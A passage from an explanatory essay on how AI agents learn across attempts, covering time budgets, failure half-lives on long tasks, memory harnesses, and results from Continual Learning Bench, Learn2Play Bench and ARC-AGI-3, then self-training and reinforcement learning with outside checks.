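These figures imply that about 19 percent of the short sessions and 60 percent of the long ones produced a usable task. Three short sessions take about as long as one long session, and if their results were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 46 percent of the time. So longer sessions help little when someone needs many tasks, but they do help when someone needs a new version of one particular task. The advantage for a particular task is probably larger than the gap between 46 and 60 percent, since some tasks are harder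 than others and repeated short sessions would keep failing on the same ones.

How much an agent can do in a fixed time depends on how quickly it gets feedback. If the model takes *g* seconds to decide on an action and the tool takes *t* seconds to respond, then in *B* seconds it can complete

*B*/(*g* + *t*)

rounds. In 1,000 seconds, a small model that decides in 5 seconds gets 200 rounds with an instant tool, and a large model that decides in 20 seconds gets 50. If the tool takes 50 seconds, they get 18 and 14, so speed hardly matters and the better decisions should win.

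*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in text adventure games. In the game Detective, with instant responses and one or two minutes to play, a model with 8 billion weights beat versions with 14 and 32 billion. When each response took about 50 seconds, the largest model won all four games. The very smallest models did badly at any speed, because extra attempts didn't make up for how little they could do in each.

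Models were also bad at planning around a deadline. Given three-quarters of its usual time and a tool for checking the clock, GPT-5.1 finished only 34 percent of a set of math problems on time and checked the clock on only 8 percent of the set.

### Longer tasks

Giving an agent more time for the same task is different from giving it a task that would take a person longer. A longer task usually has more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

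Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analyzed results that METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. He found that a very simple model described the agents about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. For every minute a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of failing. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length *H*, its chance of success on a task of length *L* is

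0.5^(*L*/*H*).

*H* works like the half-life of a radioactive material, so the chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by *H*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 percent success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes for that success rate, which is within the margin of error. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 70 percent chance on one day's work has a 49 percent chance on two days' work.

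Such a curve would arise if a task had many steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord takes this as a hint that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If an agent could find and repair half of the mistakes that now make it fail, its half-life would double. If it could repair 90 percent, its half-life would be ten times as long. Skill at revision may therefore matter much more in a task that takes a week than in writing a single paragraph.

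People's success rate declined more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. Ord says a constant failure rate would predict 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but that is the prediction for 6 hours. The prediction for 12 hours is 0.4 percent, so people exceeded it by even more than he suggests.

People may do better on long tasks because they notice and repair their mistakes. But Ord points out that the pattern could also come from averaging people with different abilities, much as averaging can change the shape of a learning curve. If half the people had a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest had one of 9 hours, the group would succeed 51 percent of the time at an hour and a half and 20 percent at 12 hours. Those figures are very close to the data, even though no one's failure rate would decline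 as a task went on. Settling the question would require testing the same people on tasks of many lengths.

Agents have improved a lot since those measurements. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If a typical task in that range takes three hours and Ord's formula holds, their half-life grew from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours in seven months. By the same formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have about a 12 percent chance of completing a three-hour task, although its half-life comes from METR's tasks, which were different from OpenAI's.

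We can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether agents still fail at a constant rate, because it covers only one range of task lengths. Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves its models to users.

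## Learning from one attempt to the next while the model's weights stay fixed

An agent that spends three hours learning how an unfamiliar program works will need about as long next time if it starts from scratch. To avoid that, developers use software called a harness to save some of what the agent learned and put it back in the model's context before the next attempt. The harness determines what the model sees, what it keeps and what it can do, but it doesn't change the weights.

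### What a harness can keep

Suppose a model writes an essay every week and Ruth's teacher comments on each one. The simplest harness has the model reread every earlier essay and comment before it starts a new one. The model could instead write notes for itself, such as "She called the opening vague." It could turn several comments into a general rule, such as "Open with a scene." Or it could save a program, such as one that flags any opening containing the word "centuries."

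A full history keeps details that nobody has yet recognized as important, but it gets long. If each essay and its comments take up *L* tokens, then over *N* essays the model reads

*L* · *N*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens of history. With 3,000 tokens per essay, that is about 2.3 million tokens over 40 essays, and a context of 128,000 tokens would be full after 42. Notes of 500 tokens would add up to less than 20,000 over the same 40 essays. When the context fills up, the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction.

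Rules are short and can apply to essays on other topics. But the model may base a rule on very little evidence. If the teacher happened to like one essay that opened with a question, a rule to open with questions could make the next ten worse. If the harness kept only the rule, the model couldn't see that it came from a single essay. A saved program can be wrong in the same way, but the model can test it on earlier essays if the harness kept them.

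### Reward with and without experience

A high score on the tenth task doesn't show that a model learned anything from the first nine, because it might have scored just as well on the tenth alone. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran every system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once without.

In one of the six kinds of work, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

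The gain on each question is the reward with history minus the reward without it. To compare different kinds of work, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (*r*_with − *r*_without) / (*r*_max − *r*_without).

For example, if an agent saves 40 percent of its queries without history and 55 percent with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25 percent. Question difficulty and the model's general ability affect both runs, so the subtraction mostly removes their effect. Richard Hake used the same kind of measure in 1998 to compare physics courses.

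The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six kinds of work. The Mem0 harness extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps one long conversation and compacts it when necessary.

| What the harness keeps | Model | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
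| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Compacted conversation (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
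| Notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Plain history gained more than any other system, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms systems built to manage memory. That is clearly true of the playbook, which cost more than three times as much as plain history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The evidence is weaker for the other systems. Mem0 did as well as plain history with GPT-5.4, notes did slightly better than plain history with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Code's score is within the margin of error of the best one. A developer could reasonably try plain history first.

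Gains also varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Code gained 65 percent in sales forecasting and 44 percent in the database task, but averaged about 9 percent across the other four tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with plain history learned almost nothing from playing poker, changing a codebase or analyzing medical studies. Experts had confirmed that the medical studies shared a learnable structure, but none of the systems found it, and spurious correlations seem to have misled them.

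Histories and notes helped at different times. The researchers compared the gain on the first question after a change, when the agent has only old lessons, with the gain on later questions, when it has had new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with notes retained the most from before a change, while plain history and Claude Code adapted faster afterward. GPT-5.4 with plain history retained almost nothing useful after a change, so a model can have a record in its context and still benefit little from it.

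Nobody gave these tasks to people, so the 25 percent can't tell us whether a person would have learned more.

### When a summary loses the evidence

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same methods on 20 text games with invented rules. Some of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. A model can't know this from its training, so it has to find out by playing. Agents played each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games, then repeated the series twice from scratch. The researchers scaled the scores so that 100 was the best possible or their best estimate of it.

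The table gives averages for Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. Improvement is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few.

| What the agent keeps between attempts | Improvement | Best score in a series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.6 | 52.3 |
| Procedures from successful attempts (AWM) | +0.8 | 51.3 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | +6.2 | 58.7 |
| Reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +6.7 | 57.3 |
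| Reflections on each attempt (Reflexion) | +10.0 | 60.0 |
| Full history | +11.4 | 57.6 |

Agents that kept nothing didn't improve, as the symmetry argument predicts for a model at fixed capability. Agents that kept only procedures from their successes hardly improved either. They may have had too few successes to learn from, but they also discarded the record of what didn't work, which is much of what a person learns from practice.

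Plain history produced the most improvement on average, though not the highest best score. Its advantage depended on the model. With Kimi K3, it matched or beat the other five methods on every measure. With Opus 5, agents that kept reasoning lessons, reflections or full histories all improved by 11 or 12 points.

Li and colleagues give an example of a rule doing harm. In the game GemForge, players fuse gems into more valuable ones, and the best possible raw score is 791. An EvoTest agent fused jade with opal and got slag. Its instructions for the fifth attempt then banned fusing any gems from the second or third tier, which ruled out many combinations it had never tried. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The researchers caution that one such case doesn't prove that summaries caused the difference in the averages.

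Another agent made this mistake even though it could still see the full record of its earlier attempts. After one failed fusion, it wrote that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426.

What the model can do with the record seems to matter more than the record's form. The methods in the table follow a fixed procedure for choosing actions and updating memory. OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, instead lets the model decide when to look back at earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. With Opus 5, the average best score was 60.9 for plain history (an improvement of 11.4 points), 74.5 for OpenCode (21.3 points) and 81.8 for Claude Code (27.1 points). Some of the gap comes from being able to write programs rather than from memory.

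With Kimi K3, OpenCode also used 56 percent fewer input tokens than plain history, partly because it carried out several actions from a single response, so the model didn't have to process the record again before each one.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of AI reasoning, launched a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of allowed actions, but not the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what the cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and a player can use what it learned on one level on the next, which is somewhere between revising one attempt and learning across several.

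ARC-AGI-3 scoring compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100 percent means matching or beating that baseline on every level of every game.

In March, the best score by a model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7 on games that are not public. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8 percent, although OpenAI says the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

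OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the difficulty to the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

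OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of deleting it. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each change, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above what an ordinary first-time player manages, and GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to that player's level than the official score suggested.

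OpenAI sells the service that has these settings, so it had a reason to publicize the result. The Decoder's comparison of OpenAI's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent isn't fair, because Opus 5 used the official harness and its score appears to come from the non-public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had also done worse. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". He considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

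### What preserving the reasoning changed

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter harness, the software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. The two results for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, are close to a controlled experiment on memory because both used the same games and weights.

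*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the scores and the total cost of each run at different reasoning effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

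With only its notes, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it thought harder, and it cost less to run because it needed fewer moves. When it could reuse its earlier reasoning, extra effort made almost no difference. This suggests that a lot of the effort in the first column went into redoing reasoning the model had already done. Taking good notes is a kind of judgment, since the model has to guess which facts it will need three levels later, and it apparently often guessed wrong.

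GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. It described each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. But the action count doesn't include the thinking between actions. A person could also spend an hour planning every move on paper, but most people playing a puzzle game probably try moves without planning that much.

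The position at the end of 2026 is much the same, with more models near the top. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores by harness from the results the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
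| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's page lists the 97.7 for Fable 5.2 without labeling the harness. The harness must be the one that preserves reasoning, since Fable's standard score is 81.2.

Better memory can't explain all the progress since March. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, both without their earlier reasoning. Most of that increase probably comes from the new model, which would mean that training had made it better at learning an unfamiliar game. People similarly draw on games they have already played when they learn a new one.

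Smaller models mostly still fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small solves 82 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model sees worked examples and must produce an answer, but it scores only 2.6 percent on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61 percent on the puzzles and 2.8 percent on the games. Inferring a rule from examples someone else has chosen is evidently much easier than deciding what to try.

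### Programs that describe the game

Some of the best results with older models came from harnesses that had the model write programs. Zeng and colleagues had it write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the moves so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this method scored 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13 percent with the official harness. Part of the gain came from selection, because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. But replaying the weak games could not alone raise a score from 13 to 95 percent unless the second attempts were far better than the first.

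A program is easier to check than a note in plain English. If it predicts that a block will move left and the record shows the block moving right, the program is wrong. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict that logs every frame of the game and acts on a proposed rule only if the rule reproduces the full recorded history. This check would have stopped a false rule about a game's physics, but not the overcautious rule in GemForge, since no recorded attempt contradicted it.

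Another agent on that list, Tycho, keeps one growing conversation for each game and can have a second agent write a program that encodes the game's rules. It scored 100 percent on the public games for $2,986, or about $120 per game.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much cheaper system that kept all its lessons in files. It ran on a single graphics card for nine hours, using a compressed version of an open model. The agent tested its ideas with short bursts of actions and saved the rules it had confirmed, the hypotheses it had ruled out, and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6 on the competition's public leaderboard. Keeping the ruled-out hypotheses seems especially sensible, since the method that derives procedures from successes discards them. Frieder doesn't credit any single component, and one of the submissions also used weights trained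 beforehand by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

### People and models in the same games

ARC-AGI-3 uses people mainly as a baseline for comparison, and its score doesn't show how quickly anyone improves. A few experiments have followed people and models over repeated attempts at the same task.

In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), Jiayin Wang and colleagues compared language models with eight people at Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. The models improved with experience, but more slowly and less steadily than the people did.

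Eight people is too few to measure human learning well. The 95 percent confidence interval for an average of eight people extends about 0.84 standard deviations either way, so a different eight could easily have given a noticeably different average. The models are from 2025 or earlier, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. Most people already know how to play Twenty Questions, and models have read about it, so the experiment measures how well players refine a familiar strategy more than how well they discover new rules.

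Learn2Play Bench is a better test in these respects. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface as the agents, and the hidden rules were new to everyone. The researchers paid the students and added a bonus for the highest scores. The students couldn't use AI or write code.

| Player | Best score in a series | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
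| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| OpenCode with Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| Opus 5, keeping nothing | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The best people outscored every agent, as Li and colleagues emphasize, but the top human score is a best-of-N result. For each game, the researchers took the highest score among 21 to 30 people, and a different person could win each time. Claude Code's 81.8 is an average over its three series, with no selection among them. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the best of 25 would be about two standard deviations above average, which would account for the whole 41-point gap between the average participant and the best one.

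An equal comparison would use either the best of 25 series by the agent or the average student. The average student's best score was 43.6, slightly more than half of Claude Code's. When Opus 5 kept nothing between attempts, it averaged only 36.6, but its best score reached 53.4 purely because it had several tries. The average student's best score was therefore lower than Opus 5's, even though only the student could learn from earlier attempts.

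The students' low average may reflect effort as much as ability. In the game Model Auditor, players test a hidden machine and then predict what it will do. One of the two highest-scoring people ran 40 tests on the first attempt, then 17, 17, 1 and none. The other ran 17, then 40, then none. They may have felt confident or been fed up. An agent in the same game wrote a program to search for the machine's formula, then used algebra to check that no other formula fitted, and scored 100 on its last two attempts. The students could not have done that without code.

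Claude Code also improved by 27 points, compared with 10 for the average participant, and by this measure it improved more than the best people did. A straight line fitted to all the attempts puts the best people slightly ahead, with a gain of 7.3 points per attempt compared with 6.6 for Claude Code. Selection favors the best people here too, because someone who improves a lot is more likely to end up with the highest score.

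The best human player still beat OpenCode with Opus 5.5 in GemForge and Grapevine, where a player has to find new strategies. The agent did better in Model Auditor, and in RedEye, where it had to combine clues and then carry out a long rescue in the right order.

### Trying something different after a setback

Li and colleagues suggest that people do well in games like GemForge because they explore more. They compared the best three people in each of the ten games that stay the same between attempts with six of the Opus 5 agents, excluding Claude Code and OpenCode. They measured how similar each sequence of actions was to the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, so people varied their actions more. The researchers point out that this doesn't necessarily mean people explored well, since careless play can also vary a player's actions.

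After their score fell, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people recover better from failures.

I would expect a figure of about 22 percent from luck alone.

If a player's scores were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the third score would be the best so far a third of the time, the fourth a quarter of the time, and so on, whether or not the previous score had fallen. Seven of the ten games had five attempts and three had ten, so the average chance of a new best would be 22 percent. An agent that learned nothing would therefore match the rate these agents achieved. Most of them did learn something, but an agent that finds a decent plan and keeps repeating it won't set many new bests either.

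People recovered from 13 of 39 setbacks, compared with about 8 expected by luck, which is only weak evidence that they did better than chance. The researchers also chose these people for their high scores, which favors anyone who happened to set a new best. The difference in how much players varied their actions is based on far more data, and it fits what the agents did in GemForge.

### The same rule in a new situation

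A player who memorizes a winning sequence of moves has learned less than one who knows why it works. In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change on every attempt while the rules stay the same. For comparison, Li and colleagues also had agents play unchanging versions of these games. They measured how many points the agents gained per attempt over ten attempts.

| Agent | Same situation every time | New situation every time |
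|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| OpenCode with Opus 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 when the situation repeated, but much more slowly when it changed. A test that only repeated the same situation would have wrongly ranked Sonnet 5 higher, much as a teacher who watches only the practice session can misjudge a method of practice. The harness also made a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of improvement fell by half in OpenCode but did not fall in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, where it had been slower to begin with.

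In the game Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. In three of its five attempts, one GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets. It was following an instruction in its notes to keep choosing that position, even though the menu kept changing and the king had already rejected some of the dishes listed there. An Opus 5 agent noticed that the king's tastes stayed the same when the menus changed. It compared the dishes he had accepted with those he had refused, worked out a condition with five features, and repeatedly scored 100 on menus it had never seen.

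## Training a model on its own selected outputs

The agents in Learn2Play Bench kept their lessons as text, so the model had to process that text again before every attempt. A developer can instead build a lesson into the model by changing its weights. In the method closest to human practice, the model generates candidates, a judge picks the good ones, and training makes similar outputs more likely.

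### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better openings for essays. One round takes four steps.

1. The model writes *N* openings for each of *n* topics.
2. A judge, which may be the model itself, picks the best opening for each topic.
3. A program adjusts the weights to make the chosen openings more probable. It tries to maximize Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ is the chosen opening for topic *x*ᵢ.
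4. The new weights replace the old ones, and another round can start from there.

Suppose the model opens its library essay with a remark about the centuries 60 percent of the time, a statistic 30 percent of the time, and the locked door 10 percent of the time. The judge always prefers the locked door to the statistic and the statistic to the centuries, and training makes the model reproduce the judge's choices exactly. With four candidates per round, the probabilities change as follows:

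| Opening | Before training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centuries | 60% | 13% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| A statistic | 30% | 53% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| The locked door | 10% | 34% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

After one round of training, a single output is as good as the best of four from the original model. After two rounds it is as good as the best of 16, and after three, the best of 64. But if the original model never wrote an opening about the boy in the bus shelter, the trained model never will either. The trained model has also lost nearly all its variety.

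In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had the small model Phi-3.5-Mini write 50 answers per problem, then trained it on the ones it rated most probable. On a set of hard math problems, single sampled answers from the trained model were right 19 percent more often than the original model's greedy answers. On grade-school math, the improvement was only 2 percent. These are favorable cases, because the researchers chose tasks on which selection had already worked well and reported results from the best point during training.

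### When training becomes cheaper

Best-of-N repeats its cost for every new task, while training pays most of it once. If generating a candidate costs *g*, a comparison costs *c* and adjusting the weights costs *T*, then training on *n* topics becomes cheaper than running a knockout tournament every time after

[*n*(*Ng* + (*N* − 1)*c*) + *T*] / [(*N* − 1)(*g* + *c*)]

later uses. The numerator is the cost of the training round, and the denominator is what each later use saves.

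If generating one opening takes 1 unit of compute, a comparison takes half a unit, and each of three training passes takes 3 units per chosen opening, then a round with 1,000 topics and 32 candidates per topic takes 56,500 units. Each later use saves 46.5 units, so training uses less compute overall after about 1,215 uses.

With only four candidates per topic, training takes about 3,200 uses to break even, because each use saves much less. The calculation also assumes that a single draw from the trained model is as good as the best of 32. If it is only as good as the best of eight, the alternative is a smaller tournament of eight, and training on the best of 32 takes about 5,400 uses to break even. A company with a million users would reach that number quickly, but Ruth, who writes a few essays a year, is better off drawing 32 candidates each time.

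### Sharpening

A model can improve by training on outputs it selects itself, even though its own judgments add no new information. Huang and colleagues explain this as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on outputs that the model already rates highly but doesn't reliably produce.

In the simplest version, the model rates an answer by the total probability it assigns to the text. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it chooses the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60 percent, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or B with probability 40 percent, followed by a particular ending 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with a probability of 6 percent, while the most probable text starts with B and has a probability of 36 percent. Calculating the probability of a given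 text is easy, but finding the most probable one can be very hard. Drawing many candidates and training on the most probable is a way to do that search in advance.

Sharpening helps only if the outputs the model rates highly are also good. In some of the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, partly because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

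Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, trained a small model on its own verdicts and raised its accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks from 31 to 37 percent. They argued that this works because judging is easier than generating. Their evidence was that their smallest test model wrote acceptable sentences 27 percent of the time and was right about whether a sentence was acceptable 42 percent of the time. But a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73 percent of the time, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't show whether the model's verdicts are useful for training.

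### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a better measure, the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model approves − accuracy of all its answers.

In their example, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and gets it right three times, for an accuracy of 60 percent. It then approves three of the answers, two of which are right, for an accuracy of about 67 percent. The gap is the difference, about 6.7 percentage points. A judge that approves everything has a gap of zero. The researchers also divide the gap by the room for improvement, which is 40 points here, to get about 17 percent.

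The researchers drew 128 answers per question from models of different sizes. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the Qwen-2 family, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model size | Grade-school math | Trivia | Small sudoku puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

No model gained much on trivia, since a model that has learned a wrong fact also uses it to judge its answers. On sudoku, only 9 percent of the largest model's answers were right, but 26 percent of the answers it approved were. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a finished four-by-four grid takes very little reasoning. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic in training but few checked sudokus.

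In math, the gap, measured as a share of the room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least with the more reliable ways of asking for a judgment. The gap was also larger with a better judge. It was 21.6 points when the largest Qwen-2 model judged the smallest one's answers, but −3.1 when the smallest judged the largest one's. Training the large model on the answers the small one approved would probably have made it worse.

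Repeated rounds of training soon stopped helping. On grade-school math, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format. The share of problems solved at least once rose when the models had a few attempts but fell when they had many, perhaps because the models misjudged rare correct answers as wrong and training then eliminated them.

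### Reinforcement learning with an outside check

An outside check, such as a known answer or a set of program tests, does add information. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. In a common form of this training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

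and training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight times in 99.2 percent of groups. An outside check can correct a mistake that the model makes both when answering and when judging its answers, but only if the model sometimes gets the answer right.

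### New abilities or more dependable ones

This limit is one reason many researchers think such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the original, or base, model could already produce the solutions that trained models write, and that the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts often shrinks during training.

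Training can make a model better at single attempts while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 60 percent of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy rises from 5.5 to 30 percent, but its expected coverage with 256 attempts per problem falls from 96 to 50 percent.

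In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisions that reinforcement learning had changed in a small model. The training had raised the model's accuracy on 120 contest problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90 percent of the gain. Only making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain.

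The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning when steered at a few points. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model, so training had removed some useful variety from the model's attempts. But sharpening the base model's own probabilities didn't produce the gain on these problems, so training with the outside check had added some choices that the base model didn't already favor.

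On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small, solvable steps can produce long solutions that the base model lacked. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but someone who tried the original model 256 times would probably have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

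Experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve, even though it could solve each part separately. The paper notes earlier findings that reinforcement learning could teach such combinations.

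Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities when they have to search for information in several steps, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Out of 100 such questions, with 64 attempts at each, the trained agent solved five that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model did solve. This is weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time. On math problems, which weren't part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

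The clearest expansion in the range of problems models could solve came with help from a teacher. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then added worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability and chose training problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

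These experiments suggest that training with an outside check mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, unless the training also supplies new examples or makes the model reliable enough to finish long chains of steps. They all used small models, so they don't show what the much larger training runs at the leading companies add.

### Training while the model is in use

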